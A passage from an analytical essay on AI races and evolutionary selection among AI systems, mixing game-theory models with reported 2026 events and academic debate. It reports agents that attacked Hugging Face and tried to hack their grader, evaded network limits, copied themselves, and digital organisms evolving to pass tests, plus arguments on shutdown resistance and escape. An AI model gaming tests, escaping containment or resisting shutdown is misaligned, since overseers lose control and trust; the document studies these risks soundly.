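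Defenders of a singleton can answer that it need not control everything. It could prevent war and ban a few dangerous practices while leaving provinces free to try different laws, and markets and elections could continue under it. The provinces could then learn from one another's mistakes. They could do much less about a mistake by the central authority, and they would have to trust it not to extend its powers.

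Assadi recommends caution for these reasons, and suggests that multilateral coordination may be a more promising aim than world government. He also doubts how much anyone can do. If people fear an evolutionary future because they think leaders have little influence over history, they should also expect leaders to have little ability to prevent it.

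## The race to build AI: developers who say they want to go slower

In 2026 the heads of several AI developers said they wanted progress to slow down, provided their rivals slowed down too. But AI developers have no way to check on their rivals like the air sampling that governments can use to check one another's compliance with the ozone treaty.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI led the race to build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, ahead of Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies. The people running these companies have published what they want, whereas early farmers left no record of their wishes. The race is therefore a fairly direct test of whether competition overrides competitors' wishes, as long as they mean what they say and want the same thing.

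### A game in which both players race

Suppose two developers each choose between caution and racing. If both are cautious, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is cautious and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although they would have preferred to both be cautious and get 3.

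Developers could agree to be cautious and punish cheating. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q and impose a penalty P, the expected payoff from racing is 4 − qP against a cautious rival and 2 − qP against a racing one. Caution becomes the better choice only when qP exceeds 1. If inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, the penalty must be more than 4, which is the entire payoff from racing against a cautious rival. If they catch 80%, a penalty of just over 1.25 is enough.

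Developers can also restrain each other without inspectors if they expect to compete again. Suppose each stays cautious until the other races, and then races in every later round. A developer that races first gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so neither benefits from racing first if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. This might work for ordinary products, but it fails if developers expect one round to decide the race permanently, perhaps because AI that improves itself would put the winner too far ahead to catch.

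### How much safety survives a race

Real developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

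Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

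s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models AI development as a race in which teams can move faster by skimping on safety. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, which is full safety. Here n is the number of teams, e is how hostile they are to each other, and μ is how much capability matters, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding who wins. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams are half as hostile (e = 0.5), they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

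The risk rises from 50% to 67% when the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own. The leading team can then take precautions only in proportion to its lead, because if it took more, the second team would find it worthwhile to take extra risks and overtake it. If the teams are almost level, the leader drops nearly all its precautions.

This result bears on a decision OpenAI announced in November 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI will publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI wants to use perplexity to set thresholds that no developer could pass without showing adequate safeguards. Publishing this information might help to enforce an agreement between developers, but without an agreement it could make the race worse. In the model of the race,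 teams cannot make agreements, and a rival that learned it was close behind might take more risks.

The model also assumes that less safety always means more speed. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, a commenter suggests that developers would need some safety for their systems to be effective. This seems right for some failures, since few businesses would pay for an AI agent that ignored its instructions. But developers have less commercial reason to prevent harm that falls on outsiders, as the harm from leaded petrol did, or that appears only once a system has become much more capable.

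### From a dropped pledge to a call for slower progress

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The two-player game predicts this, because a developer without a lead has the most to lose from being cautious alone.

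That summer, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

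In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying companies must now improve their models more slowly. One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. He thought this had made progress much faster since about the summer. The other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the system grading their test. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

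Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would raise q, the chance of catching a cheat. Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because it restricts agreements between rivals. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

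Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to let evaluators in too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026) reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would do little to slow the race, because more and more of it takes place inside the companies.

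Governments were less willing to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to keep the American lead and supports limits on chip exports to China, so the Chinese government had reason not to see his plan as mutual restraint.

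On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Auditors may raise the chance of catching a violation (q), but the penalty (P) is little more than embarrassment, so the incentive to race hardly changes.

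### What the pauses cost

Some developers did slow down, at least briefly. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned training run of that kind until the end of the month. In September, after another of its agents evaded restrictions on internet access, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a "real competitive cost". Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

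Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused general releases of new frontier models. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety and security was too slow.

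Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. The real loss is smaller because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's work also included fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and making its models harder to steal, which a company might do simply to protect its lead.

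Rivals kept releasing models, including four frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were still among the leaders at the end of November, so competition left them room for delays of a few weeks. That is far less than Amodei wants, since gaining one year would take almost nine six-week delays.

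OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents, and Amodei says that similar but milder ones had occurred across the industry. Caution is easier after a shared scare, because rivals have their own systems to fix and customers and governments are watching. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that developers can choose to slow down despite competition, if Amodei's account of it is right. A longer delay that continued while a rival clearly overtook the company would be much stronger evidence, but no leading developer has yet accepted one.

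### Competing to look responsible

Amodei thinks competition can favour caution, and calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, responsible practices spread partly because researchers choose employers that have them.

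This probably works best for practices that hurt a developer much less than losing a good researcher would. Delaying a model may hurt far more. Amodei also concedes that the method works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, and thinks even the company's best practices are far from adequate. He also reports that developers have let evaluators in but not quite given them the access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. States have the same difficulty when they try to prove their strength without revealing their weapons.

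### Whether they mean it and want the same thing

A company may call for a slowdown because it likes being seen as responsible. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his first essay, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest such sale in history. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) points out that xAI had also raised $20 billion to build faster. Rules can also protect established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei's proposals would let the leading developers write rules that keep others out.

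In the game, a developer that prefers mutual caution still races when it can't rely on its rival, so continued racing doesn't prove that the developers are insincere. Actions that slow a developer's own progress are better evidence. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security and was moving more than 100 other employees, and OpenAI stopped training its best models. The staff letter is also harder to dismiss as marketing, since 1,224 people signed it and many of them would presumably profit from faster progress. But Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge when keeping it looked likely to set the company back, which is a reason to doubt Amodei's assurance that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

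In September, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He may think each company can judge for itself when to wait. A company that is behind also has less to gain from a slowdown that keeps competitors in their current positions.

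If Zuckerberg prefers open competition, the game's payoffs are wrong for Meta, and an agreement to slow down would make it worse off by its own standards. The other developers could still slow down without Meta, or governments could force it to join, but forcing it would mean that some people's choice had prevailed over another's. One dissenting executive would not matter much, but the president of the United States also prefers to race, and he has far more power over the outcome than any company. The race is therefore partly a trap that its participants would like to escape and partly a contest between people who want different things.

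Supporters of a slowdown disagree about what it should involve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety improves. Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to help improve later ones. The two proposals could be combined, but each company would have to accept the limits that hurt it most.

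### Whether to stop alone

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. If AI needs six more generations to escape human control, and nothing else advances during the waits, waiting 14 days each time would delay its escape by 84 days. On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants from Congress would delay it by 360 to 540 days, close to his extra year or two. Anthropic has not adopted that longer wait on its own. Häggström objects that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

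Some people want AI developers to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. Scott Alexander, whose essay on Moloch described how competitors get trapped in races like this, opposes the strategy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so he places much of his hope for a good outcome in cases where the race continues. In those cases, he argues, it helps if companies and employees who take the danger seriously are still building AI, and SURA would take them out of the race. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that people who quit while raising the alarm do have an effect.

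Part of this dispute is about the payoffs. If mutual racing is so dangerous that each developer gets 0.5 from it instead of 2, a developer facing a racing rival does better to stop, because it still gets 1 by being cautious. But this assumes that stopping makes the world safer. If a less careful rival would build the same system a month later, the company that stopped might gain only a month's delay and lose its influence over how the system was built. If its decision to stop persuaded governments to act, it could gain much more.

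### Whether the outcome is already fixed

Mechanize, a company founded in 2025 to automate all work, thinks such decisions hardly matter. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), its founders claim that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. They point out that separate inventors often invent the same device at about the same time, and that civilisations with no contact developed many of the same things. In their view, someone will build AI that replaces workers because it will be worth far more than AI that only assists them. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

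Simultaneous invention is good evidence that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention, but much weaker evidence about how or when people will use it. Governments eventually got rid of almost all CFCs, for example. Mechanize can fairly reply that AI that can do most jobs would be much harder to give up than CFCs were, because it would bring enormous wealth and power. Dafoe's argument about military and economic competition supports this reply, though it leaves people more freedom over decades than over centuries.

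Amodei's argument depends on only a small part of that freedom. He expects powerful AI to arrive and rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", but he believes the dangers of AI depend heavily on how carefully companies build it. If he is right, a delay of a year or two could matter a great deal, even if every technology eventually appears in the order Mechanize expects.

Mechanize also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI developers the simulated tasks they use to train models to do jobs. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but believing the argument can help make it come true, since a developer that expects its rivals to race no matter what it does has no reason to offer them an agreement to slow down.

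## AI systems: whether selection would make them selfish

The race between developers also determines which AI systems people copy or abandon. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects this competition to favour systems that act against human interests, even if no one intends to build them. Samuel Butler made a similar forecast about machines in 1863. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases its forecast on Lewontin's three conditions, so readers can examine the argument step by step.

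### How selection could favour selfish systems

The first step is to show that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection. They vary because banks, armies and hobbyists adapt AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to different purposes. New systems resemble old ones because developers usually modify earlier versions, and even a model trained from scratch reuses older designs and data. Systems also differ in fitness, since people copy some far more than others.

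It is hard to dispute that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, but that is little evidence that selection would make them selfish. Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's own examples, meet the same conditions, and selection among them gave users more or less what they wanted. Users abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, and Microsoft based its replacement on the technology behind Google's Chrome.

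The second step is that competition will weaken people's control over which AI systems succeed. Hendrycks expects firms to check an agent's work carefully at first, then less and less as months pass without a mistake. They will give it vaguer goals and more authority, because a firm that insists on checking everything will fall behind. He thinks competition has already made AI harder to control. Engineers could read the rules that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The systems that replaced such programs learn from data and can do far more, but even their makers don't fully understand them.

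The third step in Hendrycks's argument is that selection tends to favour selfish AI systems. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread it at others' expense, even if it doesn't intend to. He compares male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by rivals. The lions aren't trying to spread their genes, but a gene for sparing the cubs would die out. Similarly, an AI agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes make more money for its owner. A firm is also more likely to keep an agent if switching it off would disrupt the business. And agents can spread by merely seeming useful, because people tend to reward answers that match what they already believe.

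Selection can also favour helping others, usually relatives or partners who return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people if AI systems eventually stopped needing them. He also doubts that it would be enough for some developers to build kind systems, because he expects less kind ones to outcompete them. But he does not think this outcome is inevitable, and he proposes better-designed motivations for AI agents, limits on what they may do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

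Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. His definition often covers a system that takes over a clerk's job, even if its owner told it to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, also applies the word to a system that helps people build AI that is more intelligent but harder to understand. Both systems might be obedient, so their spread is not evidence that selection will produce disobedient ones. Institutions could still come to neglect people even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

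### What people choose to copy

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who put the chance of doom above 80%, had relied on verbal arguments. Cowen wanted a formal model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics.

People will copy the AI systems that please them, at least for a while, and Cowen doubts that most people want ruthless assistants any more than ruthless employees. People can also give AI systems contracts that tie rewards to results, as employers do with staff they can't watch all day. In standard theory, such a contract can work perfectly if the worker doesn't mind risk. A worker who dislikes risk will do less than the ideal amount, but usually still a fair amount. And if AI systems did nothing useful, people might stop investing in them. The argument about contracts assumes that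 an AI system values the reward and can't get it by faking the results.

A toy model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose one version of an agent always follows the rules, while another breaks them when it pays and so gets 10% more work done. Firms copy agents in proportion to the work they do, and in each round developers catch and delete some of the rule-breakers. If they catch a share d, the rule-breakers' fitness relative to the others is

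1.1 × (1 − d)

The rule-breakers' fitness falls below 1 if developers catch more than about 9% of them per round. If developers catch 20%, fitness is 0.88 and the rule-breakers dwindle. If customers dislike rule-breaking enough to cancel the 10% advantage, as Cowen might expect, catching even a small share is enough to make them dwindle.

Suppose a third version breaks the rules just as profitably but in ways that tests rarely reveal, so developers catch only 2%. Its fitness is 1.078. If it started as one agent in a thousand among rule-followers, it would make up half of all agents after about 92 rounds, even though the same testing removes the obvious rule-breakers.

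The time developers have to notice also depends on the length of a round. If each round is a product release, with one every two months, 92 rounds take about 15 years. If agents rewrite their own instructions every day, 92 rounds take three months. Hendrycks imagines AI systems modifying themselves hundreds of times an hour.

Researchers have since begun to build the kind of formal model Cowen asked for. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three processes. In Darwinian evolution, selection acts among existing versions of a model or agent. In Lamarckian evolution, later versions inherit what earlier ones learned. In agent-directed evolution, the agents themselves decide where to focus their search for improvements. Only the first is clearly selection in the sense of Price's equation. An improvement that an agent learns and passes on belongs in the equation's transmission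 term.

### Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich published the fullest reply to Hendrycks in 2025. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that these are only minimal. They borrow the idea of Darwinian spaces from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats selection as a matter of degree. A population's place in such a space depends on how closely it resembles a textbook case along several dimensions:

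- **Fidelity:** how accurately copying preserves traits. Selection needs accurate copying with occasional changes.
- **Smoothness:** whether small changes in a trait usually make small differences to success, so that a population can improve step by step.
- **Intrinsic success:** how far individuals succeed because of their own traits rather than by accident.
- **Reproductive specialisation:** whether only certain parts reproduce, as eggs and sperm do in animals.
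- **Line of inheritance:** whether traits come only from a few parents or also from unrelated contemporaries.
- **Direction:** whether anyone with foresight produces the variants or chooses among them.

Evolution in animals is close to the textbook case on all of these, but AI development often isn't. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so it is unclear how much new variation would come from copying errors rather than from engineers. Engineers can also make large changes to a system all at once, and firms borrow one another's methods, as the makers of cornets did.

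Borrowing may make AI evolution less like the textbook case without making it safer. Bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance partly by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI system might similarly find and add code it needed to survive. Boudry and Friederich therefore base most of their argument on direction, and especially on who does the selecting.

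### Dogs, cats and AI agents

Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Dogs are domesticated in this sense, but house cats are only partly so, because most choose their own mates. People have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold for both dogs and wolves, but selection has had very different results in the two animals.

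The philosophers think Hendrycks overlooks this difference. He shows that AI systems undergo selection in a broad sense that includes artificial selection, then predicts the traits that blind selection tends to produce. But a prediction about selfishness depends on who is choosing and what they want, regardless of whether we call breeding "natural selection".

A domesticated AI system could still be dangerous. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich argue only that market competition can make a technology safer when customers and regulators demand safety, not that it is always harmless. Flying became safer this way, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its poor security. But a plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers. When a product mainly harms outsiders and the harm is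 hard to see, as with leaded petrol, competition can keep it on the market for decades.

Boudry and Friederich's comparison is also dated. They noted that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself, but developers now use AI to help build its successors. They anticipated this and argued that an intelligent AI would plan its own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. That seems right, but it isn't very reassuring, because if AI systems decide what gets copied, the results will depend on what those systems are trying to achieve.

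The philosophers Boudry and Friederich describe AI systems that reproduce without human supervision as going feral. They agree with Hendrycks that if such systems competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection could make them seek dominance and resist being switched off. They also cannot rule out that someone will set up such a contest deliberately, or that systems will escape by accident. But they disagree with Hendrycks about whether an ordinary market would have the same effect.

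### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

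The argument that selection could make AI systems selfish draws on decades of experiments with digital evolution. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, short programs copied themselves in a computer's memory and competed for space and processing time. Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions and allowed copying errors. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Resistant hosts followed, and then programs that exploited the parasites. The programs evolved to exploit one another without being intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* makes the same point about rabies, a simple virus that can manipulate the mammals it infects.

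Tierra shows that blind selection can produce exploitation in software, but not that commercial AI is evolving blindly, and Ray's programs never left their protected environment. Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving closer to an ecosystem. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that success depends on standard programming tests, so people still decide what counts as fit. In a shorter PNAS commentary, he argued that AI remains domesticated.

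Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have two main objections to the comparison with domestication. The first is that breeders usually select for traits that don't affect whether people can control an animal, such as coat colour or the taste of its milk, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might make them harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human champions without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while developers are training agents to use computers and write software, skills that could help an agent escape.

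The second objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose developer has published it. A firm may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for holding attention, and a criminal for evading filters. Boudry replies that medieval dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders, and that breeders' varied tastes make AI systems less likely to all become selfish in the same way. He compares attention-holding AI to cigarettes, which their makers chose to make addictive.

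People would be to blame for such systems, but most people might still not get what they want. Like the buyers who each pick the cheaper egg, users who each pick the agent that gets the most done could together fill the economy with agents that none of them wanted.

### What breeders can't see

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even when people fully control it. As systems grow more complex, developers can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Controlling an agent by requiring permission for every action also makes it less useful.

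The first problem is partly statistical. If an agent passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent used a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. Even this estimate assumes that the agent behaves the same way in use as in tests.

Digital organisms have evolved to behave differently when tested. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who helped create a system called Avida, tried to stop his organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction eventually sped up anyway, because he had given every mutant the same inputs in the test and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. He then varied the inputs, but some organisms evolved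 to use their faster methods only part of the time, so some passed by chance.

A selfish and intelligent AI might pretend to be obedient so that people would keep copying it. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their objection works against this argument, but Ofria's organisms evolved to get past a test without any intention to deceive. This required only a gap in the test and many generations of inherited variation. In the toy model, the version that developers catch only 2% of the time could spread in the same way.

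Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that judging AI systems by their behaviour is risky, but notes that breeders judged plants and animals this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This sometimes went badly, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous. A breeder could usually limit the damage by destroying the plants, whereas an AI developer may have millions of copies in use before a fault appears. The developer can still withdraw or correct the copies it controls.

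Uncontrolled copies of an AI system would be much harder to remove. Researchers have reported AI systems copying themselves to other computers without authorisation. Müller and colleagues say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Any incomplete attempt to delete the copies would leave those hardest to delete, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the three scientists therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

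Boudry supports banning self-replicating agents but thinks some will plausibly escape eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the escaped ones. He says parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though he acknowledges that human hunters drove several large animals to extinction. Parasites need living hosts, and escaped AI systems would at first need people to maintain computers and power stations. That need would protect people less if machines could do the maintenance.

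The two sides also disagree about how much proof to require before acting. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that excessive caution can also cause harm, citing countries that suspended a COVID vaccine over rare blood clots even though the disease caused far more of them. He accepts a stronger case for caution when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible. Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they differ more over how close the danger is than over what to do.

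In a letter to PNAS that July, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complained that regulators can't enforce a distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless they can measure it. They would assess five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can create new copies or instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
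- whether it can rewrite or recombine them
- whether rewards, popularity or success at evading controls favour some versions over others
- whether it can reach outside resources, such as websites and cloud computers

Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, and to block systems from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They also propose running agents in isolated environments, logging risky actions independently and testing whether agents can be shut down. Regulators would still assess how capable a model is, but would also ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" Rana and Singh don't specify in their letter how much persistence or variation is acceptable, but ancestry records would at least provide data on whether selection is happening.

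### Whether training is selection for survival

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its answers score better. This changes the model without producing successors, much as practice changes a person. Selection among whole systems happens when a developer compares several trained versions and keeps one, or when users choose between products.

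Boudry uses this difference to argue that AI systems have no real interest in surviving. A moth whose wings deceive birds leaves more offspring, so its genes spread. He says a deployed language model that produces a falsehood gets no similar benefit, because deceiving people doesn't affect how widely the model spreads. In his view, apparent deception is often the model continuing a story, as it would if asked to write a romance.

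His claim about spreading seems too strong. If users like a flattering falsehood, and the developer uses their ratings to train or choose the next version, the falsehood does affect what gets copied. Hendrycks describes this kind of pressure, but it favours systems that please people, which is quite different from favouring systems that survive against people's wishes.

Training could also produce a system that resists being switched off, even without selection for survival. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, or as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." This argument, known as instrumental convergence, is separate from Hendrycks's, and Boudry finds it weak and speculative. If it is right, such a system could be just as dangerous as an evolved one. But the system's resistance would support Hendrycks's argument only if selection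 then spread it. Resisting shutdown would have to make agents more common, perhaps by letting them finish more work, and their successors would have to inherit the resistance.

One reader of Boudry's essay argued that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had already erased the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. The agents escaped their test environment, but their attempt to break into the system grading them suggests that they were pursuing a score. OpenAI then contained them, so this looks more like a temporary loss of control than the start of a feral population, though OpenAI may lose control again.

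Hendrycks and the PNAS scientists need to show that later systems inherit a harmful trait, and that the trait helps those systems spread despite developers' efforts to remove it. Alarming behaviour in single systems is not enough. Boudry needs to show that people make the decisions, and that they can see a harmful trait in time and want to remove it. He cites an argument by the writer Will Rinehart that newer models do better on tests of whether they behave as intended. Either successful domestication or selection for passing the tests would produce that result.

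No one has yet documented a population of AI systems becoming more selfish through selection over many generations. The argument for expecting this is strongest where agents copy or modify themselves quickly and tests seldom reveal selfishness. It is weakest where developers release a few large models a year and customers can easily tell when one misbehaves.

### People and AI as a single unit

Selection might instead act on people and AI together. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey compares this possibility to the origin of complex cells, when two independent microbes merged and came to reproduce as one. He thinks a person and a personal AI device could become such a unit under three conditions.

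First, the person and the device must affect each other's success, including how many children the person has. Rainey says phones already do this by influencing people's health and choice of partner. Second, children must inherit the person-device partnership. They already inherit their parents' genes, so parents would only need to copy what their devices had learned onto their children's devices. Third, laws or customs would initially have to make everyone carry a device and pass on its contents. Partnerships that worked well would then produce more partnerships like themselves, and people would eventually depend on the devices so much that no rule was necessary.

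Rainey supports this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing green and the other red. Researchers mixed them in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they picked 30 of the mixtures and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they picked the mixtures closest to half red and half green, both strains survived. By imposing this rule from outside, the researchers made selection act on whole mixtures as well as on each strain.

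For people, 35 generations would take about 900 years. Long before then, AI companies would have replaced the software many times. They also tend to update it for all their customers at once, so a child's assistant may resemble the neighbours' assistants as much as the parents'. Without lasting differences between families, selection could not act, and Rainey's second condition would fail.

A government or religious group could try to create those differences by making families pass on their own AI systems. Rainey worries that the government or group would also insert algorithms that served its own interests. Even without such interference, a successful partnership might not make the owners happy. If a device persuaded its owners to have six children and was passed on to all six, it would spread whether or not the owners had wanted so many.

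## Institutions that no longer depend on people

People could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that steady improvements in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden takeover or a plot among machines.

People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions can't work without them. A firm that exhausts its staff runs short of workers, and a king who ruins his peasants has less to tax. If machines supplied the work and the revenue, firms and states could keep growing while people did badly.

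Institutions that depend on people don't always treat them well. Slave owners depended on slaves' labour, and farming spread even though it probably made many early farmers less healthy. Dependence protects people best when an institution needs their willing cooperation and they can withhold it, as workers do in a strike. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose even this limited protection.

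### What institutions get from people

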